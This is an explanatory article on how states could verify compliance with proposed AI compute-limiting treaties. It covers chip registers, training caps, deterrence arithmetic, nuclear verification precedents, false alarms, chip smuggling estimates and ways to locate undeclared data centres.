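# Verifying compliance with AI arms-control agreements, and why weak early enforcement can stop one from starting

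## What an AI arms-control agreement would limit, and what checking it involves

In an AI arms-control agreement, states limit how they develop or use artificial intelligence on condition that the others do the same. The idea comes from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. As with those treaties, the main difficulty is that a state that keeps its word while a rival cheats may end up worse off than if neither had signed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that states may refuse to restrain their own advanced AI because of this risk. A government deciding whether to sign would therefore want to know how it could detect cheating and what it could do in response.

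As of late November 2026, no international agreement capping AI development was in force, and the terms of such a cap existed only in proposals. The United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on the subject, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They had also reached a spoken understanding that humans must take part in military decisions, but it appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

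### Why the proposals count chips

Today's AI systems, such as chatbots, are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, computers process large amounts of data and adjust the weights until the system performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Both require vast amounts of arithmetic, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. "Compute" can mean either the number of operations a task uses or the capacity of the machines that perform them.

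AI chips are processors that carry out many of these operations in parallel. The usual yardstick is the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, which performs up to 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A single H100 would need about 96 years at full speed to do this, so developers link thousands of chips in data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the most powerful AI supercomputer of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, held $7 billion of hardware and drew 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. Larger sites have since overtaken it.

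A finished model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy, and no inspector can count the copies. Chips, however, are physical objects, and a frontier project cannot do without them, which is the first reason the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives for treating compute as one of the most promising things to check. Few firms can make these chips. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for the advanced processors inside them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the circuits. China has begun to build its own supply chain, so production may become less concentrated.

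Negotiators have a practical reason to prefer a countable limit. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, an online post about how states that distrust each other could check each other's compute, predicts that verifiability will largely determine which rules China and the United States negotiate.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI systems can do, but they use compute as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a cap left unchanged for two years would allow systems as capable as those that needed nine times the cap when the parties signed. A fixed cap therefore restricts capabilities less over time unless something also slows research on algorithms.

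### Two proposals

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival. Their draft agreement of November 2025 aims to stop anyone from building it until the danger has passed, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and hold the first two seats on its council. A technical body under the council would run the inspections. Four numbers define most of the agreement's limits.

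| Object of the rule | Level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Training of a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Any training run below the bans | Above 10²² FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Cluster of linked or co-located chips | Above the capacity of 16 H100s | Registration and a place in a monitored facility |

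The main cap is below the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, so it would forbid runs of a size that companies had already completed by 2025. Scher and colleagues chose the other numbers to fit this cap. Sixteen H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would take 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the cap of 10²⁴. A group small enough to stay off the register could therefore exceed the monitoring threshold but would find it impractical to exceed the cap. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so nearly all private owners would stay off the register. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and expect negotiators to revise them.

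States would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find their larger clusters, gather them in declared facilities and hand over a register of locations, chip types and quantities. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Existing models could keep running. Anyone planning a training run above the monitoring threshold would first submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing. To keep the caps effective, the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose training much more efficient, along with the design of better AI chips.

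Under one of the definitions, unauthorised development that breaks the training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Inspectors would therefore not have to argue about motives.

Daniel Kokotajlo and his group of forecasters take a different approach in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. Its main scenario, Plan A, describes, year by year, what they think governments should do rather than what they expect. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, summarises the plan's terms in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), but offers the summary as his own opinion.

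The two governments would begin by taking joint control of the supply of new chips and tracing existing ones. The project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips through customer records and the conspicuous size of the largest sites. Both new and existing chips would go to licensed data centres, which would be open to the other side's auditors and fitted with monitoring technology. Alexander says engineers would need one or two years to get that technology ready.

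Inside these sites, AI companies would keep training new models for commercial use, beneath a capability ceiling that both countries raise together and at the same rate. Progress would be quick in the early 2030s, then halt in the middle of the decade at systems about as able as the most gifted humans. Researchers would spend the following years using those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe. Alexander explains that the plan does not simply freeze everything for fifty years because deals between rivals tend to collapse, and because the untraced 1.5 per cent of chips could supply a secret state programme in breach of the agreement. The project estimates that such a programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Cheaper training would also eventually let people build dangerous AI on machines too small to track.

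An inspector can enforce a cap on operations by counting them while a run is under way and stopping it at the cap. Enforcing a ceiling on capability requires testing a model that already exists, at least in part, if Scher and colleagues are right that nobody can confidently predict abilities in advance. The proposals also treat research differently. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that Plan A sets no penalties for researchers who share new ideas with each other, and feared that someone would publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that the plan does include significant attempts to slow progress in algorithms. The MIRI draft would restrict this research further, but that would require policing what several thousand researchers work on.

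### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Suppose a state has joined the MIRI agreement and declared a data centre with 4,000 H100s, which it says serve finished models to the public. The operators secretly use half the chips for a new training run. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 2,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ cap in about six days.

Monitoring means collecting data about the site. Cameras, power meters and network sensors record throughout the week. Training with 2025 methods needs much more traffic between chips than inference does, so the network readings jump, but the cause of the jump cannot be determined from the readings alone.

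Verification means gathering and judging such evidence to decide whether the state has kept its obligations. If a rival government raises a concern, the MIRI draft requires the accused state to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, almost as long as the run itself takes. The state might answer that a university was using the chips for a climate simulation. Inspectors could then ask for the simulation's code, rerun part of it, and find that the results do not match the records. If the state instead turns the inspectors away, Baker and colleagues suggest that the other parties could presume a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Under the MIRI draft, the operator must switch off the chips if inspectors cannot get enough assurance about how they are being used.

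By this time the new model exists, and a finding against the state does not remove it. Enforcement means penalizing the violator or undoing its gain. The coalition's council could demand that the state give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft lets individual states sabotage or destroy the hardware. But the council acts by consensus, so if the violator were the United States or China, it could presumably block any collective response, and the other would have to choose between acting alone and doing nothing. The draft partly prepares for this by giving both countries all the technical body's information and letting each reach its own verdict.

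Enforcement can fail at different stages, and more cameras would not always help. A state might have excellent sensors but nobody able to interpret the readings in time, or it might have proof of a violation but no response it dares to use.

### The checking tasks

The imagined state cheated at a site that it had declared. It could also have falsified its reports or hidden the chips altogether, and a method that catches one kind of cheating may miss the others. Baker and colleagues divide the work of verification according to whether compute is declared, meaning that its owner reports it under the agreement, or undeclared. Their map has four tasks:

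- confirming that declared models and their outputs came about in the way the state reports, from the stated code, data and computation;
- confirming that the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require, such as a safe result on a test for dangerous abilities;
- confirming that known data centres have no unreported uses, so that the reported jobs account for the work the chips did;
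- confirming that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could serve for violations.

In the example above, every report about the chips serving the public may have been accurate. An inspector who tested only those reports would have found nothing wrong. The inspector could detect the diverted chips by comparing the reported work with the total the site could have done. If the state had moved 2,000 chips to an undeclared building before the first inspection, even a perfect account of the declared site would have missed them.

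Checking compliance with the MIRI caps mainly requires establishing how many operations a run used and whether a site has the capacity for unreported ones. Plan A requires the same checks, but its ceiling also depends on tests of what each model can do. Both proposals must deal with hidden chips, and neither promises to find them all. Plan A accepts that a small fraction may remain untraced, while the MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Passing all of these checks would show only that a state had obeyed the rule. Inspections cannot settle whether a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP keeps the world safe, which is a separate question, as Baker and colleagues say of technical rules in general.

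Alexander calls the arrangement in Plan A "trustless", meaning that it should hold even if each country expects the other to cheat as much as it can. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the parties would still have to trust the first declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. He is right that "trustless" is the wrong word, because joint audits reduce how far each state must rely on the other's good faith, but someone still has to vouch for the auditors and their instruments.

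Researchers largely agree on how much of this states could do soon. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues also think confident verification is achievable, but they expect a determined state to get round the technical methods until engineers improve them substantially. Their analysis covers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. At the speed assumed earlier, 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about ten times the computation that the MIRI cap allows. Their optimism therefore applies to a considerably looser limit than the MIRI draft's, and their analysis would not cover a six-day run like the one imagined earlier.

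## How reliable and how fast verification has to be

No inspection system can prove that a state has broken no rules, because however many sites inspectors visit, a violation may be hidden elsewhere. Negotiators therefore usually aim for adequate verification, meaning a good enough chance of detecting any violation that matters, early enough to respond before the violator gains a decisive advantage. A verifier can meet this standard while missing breaches that give nobody an advantage, so missing a six-day training run would be a serious failure under some agreements and a tolerable one under others.

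### What governments have accepted as adequate

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and the Americans asked for seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, and neither came from a seismologist, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. The talks failed to produce a full ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors.

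Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, American officials considered a treaty adequately verifiable if US intelligence would detect any militarily significant Soviet cheating in time for an effective response. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traces the long dispute over this definition. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, defended it with what he called a double bind. He argued that cheating too small to detect would not change the military balance, and so would hardly be worth the political risk, while larger violations would be detected in time. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, a conservative critique, replied that the Soviet Union had cheated anyway, often in ways that mattered militarily, and gave the SS-25 missile as an example.

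Even people who accepted Brown's reasoning could struggle to defend a particular number. One proposal to end the production of material for nuclear bombs would have tolerated secret Soviet production of up to 1 per cent of the American stockpile a year. By SIPRI's figures, that small percentage was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown said that a president who called this adequate would quite likely end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

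Some critics wanted monitors to catch every breach, arguing that a government that overlooks small breaches loses the credibility to object to large ones. Others presumed the Soviets were guilty. SIPRI quotes their maxim, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden", which no evidence could contradict because it is true by definition.

The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. Eugene Rostow, its first arms-control director, still wanted timely detection of real threats, but he also wanted treaties that would create fewer ambiguous situations. Insisting on no ambiguity would have ruled out a chemical weapons ban or a complete test ban, so officials still had to decide how much doubt to accept. The older idea survived the change of wording, and the Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) again described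 the purpose of verification as detecting militarily significant violations before they endanger security.

An AI treaty would revive the argument. The president must send the Senate a formal assessment of verification with any treaty (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). Daley expects disputes over how large an undeclared training run monitors must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. He warns that opponents could present every imaginable evasion as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable.

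### When cheating stops paying

A short calculation shows how the required reliability depends on what is at stake. Suppose a state is deciding whether to cheat. If it succeeds it gains G, and if the others catch it in time and respond effectively it loses L. Let p be the chance of timely detection, and q the chance that the response works once they have detected the violation. The state then loses L with probability pq. Otherwise it keeps G, because detection without an effective response leaves the gain in place. If complying is worth zero, the expected value of cheating is

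(1 − pq)G − pqL.

This is negative, and the agreement deters cheating, when

pq > G / (G + L).

If the gain equals the loss, pq must exceed 0.5, so with q at 0.6, p must exceed 0.83. If the gain is nine times the loss, pq must exceed 0.9. With q still at 0.6, even a perfect detector falls short, because pq can't exceed 0.6.

| Size of the gain | pq must exceed | p needed if q is 0.9 | p needed if q is 0.6 |
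|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the loss | 0.20 | Above 0.22 | Above 0.33 |
| Equal to the loss | 0.50 | Above 0.56 | Above 0.83 |
| Three times the loss | 0.75 | Above 0.83 | Impossible |
| Nine times the loss | 0.90 | Impossible | Impossible |

If q is 0.6, deterrence fails once the gain from cheating reaches 1.5 times the loss. Better sensors cannot restore it past that point, so the parties would have to improve the response, raise the penalty or reduce the gain.

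SIPRI leaves open whether a verifier should insist on a 90 per cent chance of detection or whether 30 per cent would be enough to deter a violator. The condition also helps answer this question. If detection were certain to bring an effective response, a 30 per cent chance would deter cheating only when the gain was below about 43 per cent of the loss, while a 90 per cent chance would deter it up to a gain of nine times the loss.

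Disputes that appear to be about sensors are often partly about G. In 2010 the US Senate was considering New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. According to the Washington Times (2010), a classified State Department assessment called Russia's potential benefits from cheating "questionable", given the size of the American arsenal. The Associated Press (2010) reported that Defense Secretary Robert Gates told lawmakers Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating". If both were right, G was small and a modest p would be enough. DeSutter (2010), a former assistant secretary of state for verification, disagreed in *Verification and the New START Treaty*. She judged the treaty much less verifiable than its predecessor, START, and thought cheating more dangerous because the United States lacked robust missile defences.

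Estimates of G for AI could differ far more. Daley thinks monitoring is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead would last. If a large enough lead brought permanent dominance, G might exceed any penalty the other parties could impose, and the leading state would have little reason to accept monitoring.

### Whether states demand more for dangerous weapons

If governments reasoned this way, they would insist on the strictest verification where cheating pays most. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, tested a related idea, that more dangerous weapons get stricter checks, on 31 agreements in a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. They scored each agreement from 0 to 100 on six features:

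- the number of verification mechanisms;
- the depth of inspectors' access;
- whether an independent body or the parties themselves carry out inspections;
- whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or refuse them;
- provisions on national technical means, such as satellites;
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover.

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access carried the most weight.

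Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points more on average than those on low-risk ones. START scored 58.69, New START 56.84 and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal 48.82. But there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no negotiated verification protocol, scored only 18.82, while the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly observation aircraft over one another's territory, scored 36.47, above the average for high-risk agreements. Wan and colleagues think politics explains these exceptions better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union each had the incentive and the ability to demand rigorous checks from the other, whereas negotiations among many states produced weaker checks even for equally dangerous weapons. On this evidence, an agreement between the United States and China is more likely to be strictly verified than a global convention,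 although Wan and colleagues expect oversight of AI to remain selective.

The result is suggestive at best. The team produced it during a two-day research sprint in April 2026 and chose the weights itself, though readers can change them in an online tool. Also, the score measures what an agreement provides for, which may differ from what its inspectors would catch.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found that the strongest widely used systems for verifying non-proliferation, US–Russian arms limits and test bans had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker earlier systems missed some violations. Before the 1991 Gulf War, for instance, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme partly close to research sites that were under international safeguards (Office of Technology Assessment, *Nuclear Safeguards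 and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1995). The record is encouraging about strong systems, but it cannot include violations that were never discovered.

### Detecting a violation before it is too late

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, has quantified "in time". It starts from a significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, which it sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. It then estimates the conversion time, or how long a state that had prepared everything else would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. This is 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three months for the same materials in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

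The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary gave goals of one month for detecting a sudden diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium that had not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in irradiated form, and a year for material that needed further enrichment or transmutation. Inspectors planned their sampling to give a 90 per cent chance of detection where they wanted a high probability and a 20 per cent chance where a low one was enough. The agency has since moved towards plans tailored to each state.

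Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, pointed out that the one-month goal was longer than the 7 to 10 days a state would need. He thought 7 to 10 days was realistic because workers at Los Alamos had made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But he also considered a month far too short for diplomatic pressure to work. Inspectors did not always meet even the one-month goal. In 2000 they fully met the timeliness goals at 85 per cent of facilities holding material directly usable in weapons, according to figures cited by FDD (2017), an American think tank.

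Cochran's objection applies to any agreement. Detecting a violation, judging the evidence and responding must together take less time than breakout, the time a violator needs to get from the start of cheating to a decisive gain. Detections that come too late do not count towards p.

The 2,000 diverted H100s in the earlier example would pass the MIRI draft's training cap in about six days. Suppose monitors notice the change in network traffic after one day, the accused state takes the five days the draft allows for an explanation, and officials need another day to get the chips switched off. The chips would then run for seven days, long enough to pass the cap. Switching them off while the dispute continues would avoid the five-day delay, but it would also interrupt honest operators whenever the monitors were wrong.

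Brown's double bind does not fully apply here. At the same assumed speed, 200 H100s would need about 58 days to pass the cap, and 20,000 would need about 14 hours. A larger diversion is easier to notice but leaves less time to act. Nuclear inspection is much slower, with the IAEA drawing its conclusions about a state roughly once a year (Krawec 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*).

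Breakout is harder to define for AI than for nuclear material, because passing the cap would breach the MIRI draft but would not necessarily bring a decisive gain. Experts also disagree about how much material a bomb needs, and Cochran argued for cutting the significant quantities of plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, but the physics of a bomb does not change from year to year. Nobody knows how much computation would produce a decisive AI system, and the amount is falling. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a run that takes 90 days when the parties sign would take 10 days on the same chips two years later.

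It is also unclear when the time available for detection begins and ends. Much of the preparation could be lawful research. Daley notes that developers can sometimes get new abilities from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each problem, so there may be no new training run to detect. Daley also argues that detecting a run only after someone has copied the finished model provides information but no warning. Negotiators could avoid defining a decisive gain by making the completion of any prohibited run the deadline for detection. That would be a sensible precaution for training, but it would treat some harmless breaches as emergencies and miss any advantage gained without a prohibited run.

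### False alarms

A sensitive test also flags some honest sites. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 sites, 10 of which are hiding a violation, with a test that catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest sites. The IAEA counts 90 per cent as a high detection probability and gives 5 per cent as the usual upper limit on false alarms in nuclear accounting. The inspectors would get 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of alarms would be real. If only one site were cheating, fewer than 2 per cent would be. The rate of cheating is probably low in nuclear safeguards, since the IAEA considers most states that conclude safeguards agreements genuinely committed to peaceful use, but nobody knows what it would be in a contest over AI.

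The inspectors could run a second test on every flagged site. If it had the same error rates as the first test and its errors were independent, about eight real violations and two or three false alarms would still be flagged, so about 77 per cent of the accusations would be correct. But the chance of catching a given violation would fall from 90 to 81 per cent, and the extra test would take time. With G equal to L and q at 0.6, the single test meets the required 83 per cent but the pair of tests does not. A check that makes accusations more credible can therefore make cheating more attractive, unless the greater credibility also raises q.

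Acting on every alarm would be worse. An honest state that faces one such test a month has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If any alarm led to the full penalty with probability 0.6, the state's expected loss from complying would be about 0.28L instead of zero. With G equal to L, pq would then have to exceed 0.64, which no detector could achieve because q is only 0.6.

Mistaken accusations also do lasting harm. In the early 1980s American officials blamed the Soviet Union for "yellow rain", which they believed to be a chemical weapon. SIPRI observed that even conclusive proof of a natural cause would not undo all the damage to relations. It also described a calculation in which the same satellite count of missiles in a random sample of shelters could support a finding of compliance or cheating, depending on which the analyst had assumed at the start.

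### Inspection games

In the deterrence condition, the chance of detection is fixed, but inspectors decide how often to look. Inspection games, a branch of game theory, model the choices of both the inspector and the inspected state. In a simple version, each visit uses some of the inspector's resources. If the inspector always came, the state would comply and the visits would seem wasteful, but if the visits stopped, the state would cheat. The only stable outcome is for the inspector to visit at random and the state to cheat at random, each at a rate that gives the other no reason to change.

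Suppose a visit catches a violation with probability 0.9 and the response works with probability 0.6. A visit then defeats a violation 54 per cent of the time, and if G equals L, the inspector must check about 93 per cent of the opportunities to cheat. How often the state cheats depends on the inspector's costs. If a visit costs 1 unit and saves 20 on average when a violation is under way, the state cheats 5 per cent of the time. A heavier penalty would allow fewer visits but would leave that 5 per cent unchanged. An inspector who committed in advance to visiting slightly more than 93 per cent of the time could do better, because the state would then do best by always complying. This is a reason to write inspection rates into an agreement instead of leaving them to an agency that may later want to save money.

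SIPRI conceded that such models can offer interesting descriptions of some decisions, but judged them "hopelessly inadequate" for real verification problems because of the simplifications needed to solve them. That criticism is fair when the models are used to calculate the right number of inspections, but too harsh when they are used to find out whether the obstacle is detection, response or the size of the prize.

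### Where the deterrence condition can mislead

The condition assumes that a government knows the payoffs. Engineers can calculate the chance that a network of seismometers will detect an explosion of a given size, but nobody can measure the political damage from being caught. A potential violator's beliefs about the odds and the damage matter more than the true values. Paul Warnke, the chief American negotiator on SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, suspected that the Soviet leadership underestimated US monitoring and would have been more wary of cheating if it had known more. Some secrecy can still help if it leaves a potential violator unsure of what the monitors can see.

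Complying may leave a state worse off even without false alarms. A state that expects its rival to cheat may fear falling behind, and Baker argues that weak verification therefore increases the temptation to cheat first. If G equals L and a state expects to lose a fifth of G by complying, pq must exceed 0.6 to deter cheating. With q at 0.6, perfect detection would no longer be enough.

The calculation also treats the state as a single decision-maker. A company or a military unit might break the rules without its government's approval, and the penalty might fall on people other than those who hoped to gain. Sanctions on the country would deter such a company only if it expected its government to pass the penalty on to it. SIPRI suggested that leaders who mean to comply may find it easier to prevent such breaches in a highly centralised state.

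Finally, cheating is rarely a single decision. The IAEA distinguishes the abrupt diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material from protracted diversion, in which a state removes small amounts over time. If inspectors have an independent 20 per cent chance of detection each month, they will catch a year-long violation 93 per cent of the time, but one that is over within a month only 20 per cent of the time. Weak monitoring can therefore deter slow projects but do little to deter fast ones. The 93 per cent figure is optimistic, because a hiding method that works one month will probably work the next. The values of p and q may also change over the years, which would change the incentive to sign or to stay. A state could start with a small breach, which would give it a better estimate of q than it had when it signed, and continue only if the others did little in response.

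## Finding chips that have not been declared

Even close inspection of declared sites will miss any chips that a state left out of its declaration. A verifier has two ways to look for them. It can use production and sales records to work out how many chips the state should have and compare that with what inspectors count, or it can search for places where missing chips might be running.

### Building the inventory

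New chips are easier to track than existing ones. In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) note that fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors could record each chip's identifier as the chip leaves the factory, then follow the chip through later processing to a data centre. If they also tracked the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, they could probably prevent covert chip production for years.

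Existing chips are harder to find, because millions were already in use by 2024 and nobody had tracked them centrally. States would have to list these chips and their owners in a register like the one in the MIRI draft. Buyers and sellers would update the register after any resale, and inspectors would visit the sites to check the entries. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up such a register in under a year. The main obstacle is political, since each state would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

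Inspectors could check a random sample of the declared chips instead of every one. Suppose an operator declares 5,000 chips at a site but has secretly removed 500. If inspectors pick 44 entries at random and ask to see those chips, they have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If the operator has removed only 50, they need to check about 440 for the same chance. Sampling works well for detecting large removals from a declared site, but it cannot detect chips that were never on the list.

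A count also goes out of date as soon as someone moves a chip. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest cameras and jointly monitored exits, which have precedents in nuclear treaties. Like the later MIRI draft, they propose gathering the chips in fewer places. Companies could still own the chips and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

The last step is to check that the number of chips produced equals the number that inspectors have counted plus those that owners have scrapped or that are still in transit. A shortfall shows that chips are missing, but inspectors still have to find out where they went. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a shortfall at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment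 at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Smugglers might have taken the other 50,000 to China, or the processors might have been in a warehouse. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

Small errors in the records matter because the totals are so large. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world's stock of AI chips had the computing capacity of about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025, so an inventory that missed 1 per cent would miss the equivalent of 220,000. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, 5,000 H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's training cap in a little over two days. The missing chips would therefore be enough for many prohibited runs.

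The parties would also have to agree on which chips to count. Scher and Thiergart use the American export-control definition of an advanced chip, which is based on total performance, performance density and whether the maker markets the chip for data centres. Officials have already had to revise that definition as products changed. If developers learned to train large models on gaming processors, an accurate inventory of data-centre chips could leave out much of the hardware capable of training them.

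### What smuggling reveals about the records

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers nevertheless brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing capacity and 3 per cent of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. The first adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling, giving a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the estimated number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each one handles, giving about 700,000. The agreement is reassuring, but both figures depend on guesses about what investigators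 have missed. For the first, Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted chips. It bases this rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

Individual smuggling cases can be very large. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company, although the indictment explicitly claims only that $510 million worth reached China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a single $120 million order of servers containing 2,400 H100 chips. According to Epoch AI, this order was so big that Nvidia had to send staff to inspect the site, but they were there to check that the equipment had been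 installed properly.

CNAS calculates that the smugglers in just three reported cases probably made more than twice what the US Bureau of Industry and Security spends on enforcing export controls in a year. A treaty body with more money and access to both countries could do better. An agreement would also bring cooperation that export controls lack, since selling the restricted chips is legal inside China. But a government that wanted to hide chips could help the smugglers, starting with chips that had already disappeared from the sales records.

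If 25 per cent of smuggled chips are detected, the chance that a large smuggling programme stays secret can be well below 75 per cent. If investigators had an independent 25 per cent chance of discovering each shipment, they would discover at least one of ten shipments 94 per cent of the time, but at least one of two only 44 per cent of the time. Catching a repeat offender can also expose earlier deals. But the discovery may come late. In the Supermicro case, officials put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public.

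The United States has since tightened its checks on buyers. Alexander reports in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that rules introduced in January 2026 require chipmakers to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, and to show that those customers verify the identities of their own customers. Chipmakers must also certify the physical security of the places where the chips will go. The rules formed part of a policy of selling certain chips to China. Their purpose differs from that of a treaty inventory, but they would produce some of the same records.

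### Chips that report their own location

A chip that could prove its location would make smuggling harder to conceal. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which servers around the world send messages to the chip and time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply arrives 4 milliseconds after the server sent its message, the round trip was at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. Network delays can make a chip appear farther away than it is, but never closer. Using several servers can narrow down the chip's location, though not to a particular building.

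The chip signs its replies with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Anyone who extracts the key can put it in another device at the approved location and move the real chip elsewhere. H100s already contain such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would be secure against a capable government. In 2024 they expected a dependable system to take two to four years, mostly because of the security work. The method also requires an internet connection. If a chip stops answering, that is a reason for suspicion, but it does not show where the chip is.

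Once secure chips were available, it would take more than a year for them to make up most of the world's stock. Engineers might move faster by attaching a separate secure processor to each existing chip and enclosing both in a case that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that development would take one to two years, and producing and fitting the devices another year. But someone has to find a chip before fitting a device to it, so location reporting is more useful for keeping track of chips already in an inventory than for finding those missing from it.

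### Searching for the missing chips

Large data centres are difficult to conceal because satellites can photograph the construction of the buildings and their power supply. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with what was visible at two sites, in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and at xAI's Colossus in Memphis. It found inconsistencies and concluded that official construction timelines and permits are not enough on their own. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI combines satellite images with building permits and other local documents to map American data centres, including their owners and power output. A secret military project would not leave the same public paperwork.

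Almost all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, so photographs of cooling equipment and infrared images can help to distinguish it from a warehouse. They are less useful for telling AI chips from other servers, or a data centre from a factory that gives off a lot of heat. Scher and Thiergart think cooling may be the best visible clue, but they expect that a state could disguise it.

Power use has a similar weakness. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts, and in 2024 more than 80 per cent of data centres' electricity went to uses other than AI. An analyst looking for an unexplained 6-megawatt load would find many with innocent explanations. Newer chips make detection harder, because performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. On that trend,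 the same computing capacity would need only about 1.5 megawatts after three years. A covert project that could not replace its old chips would not benefit.

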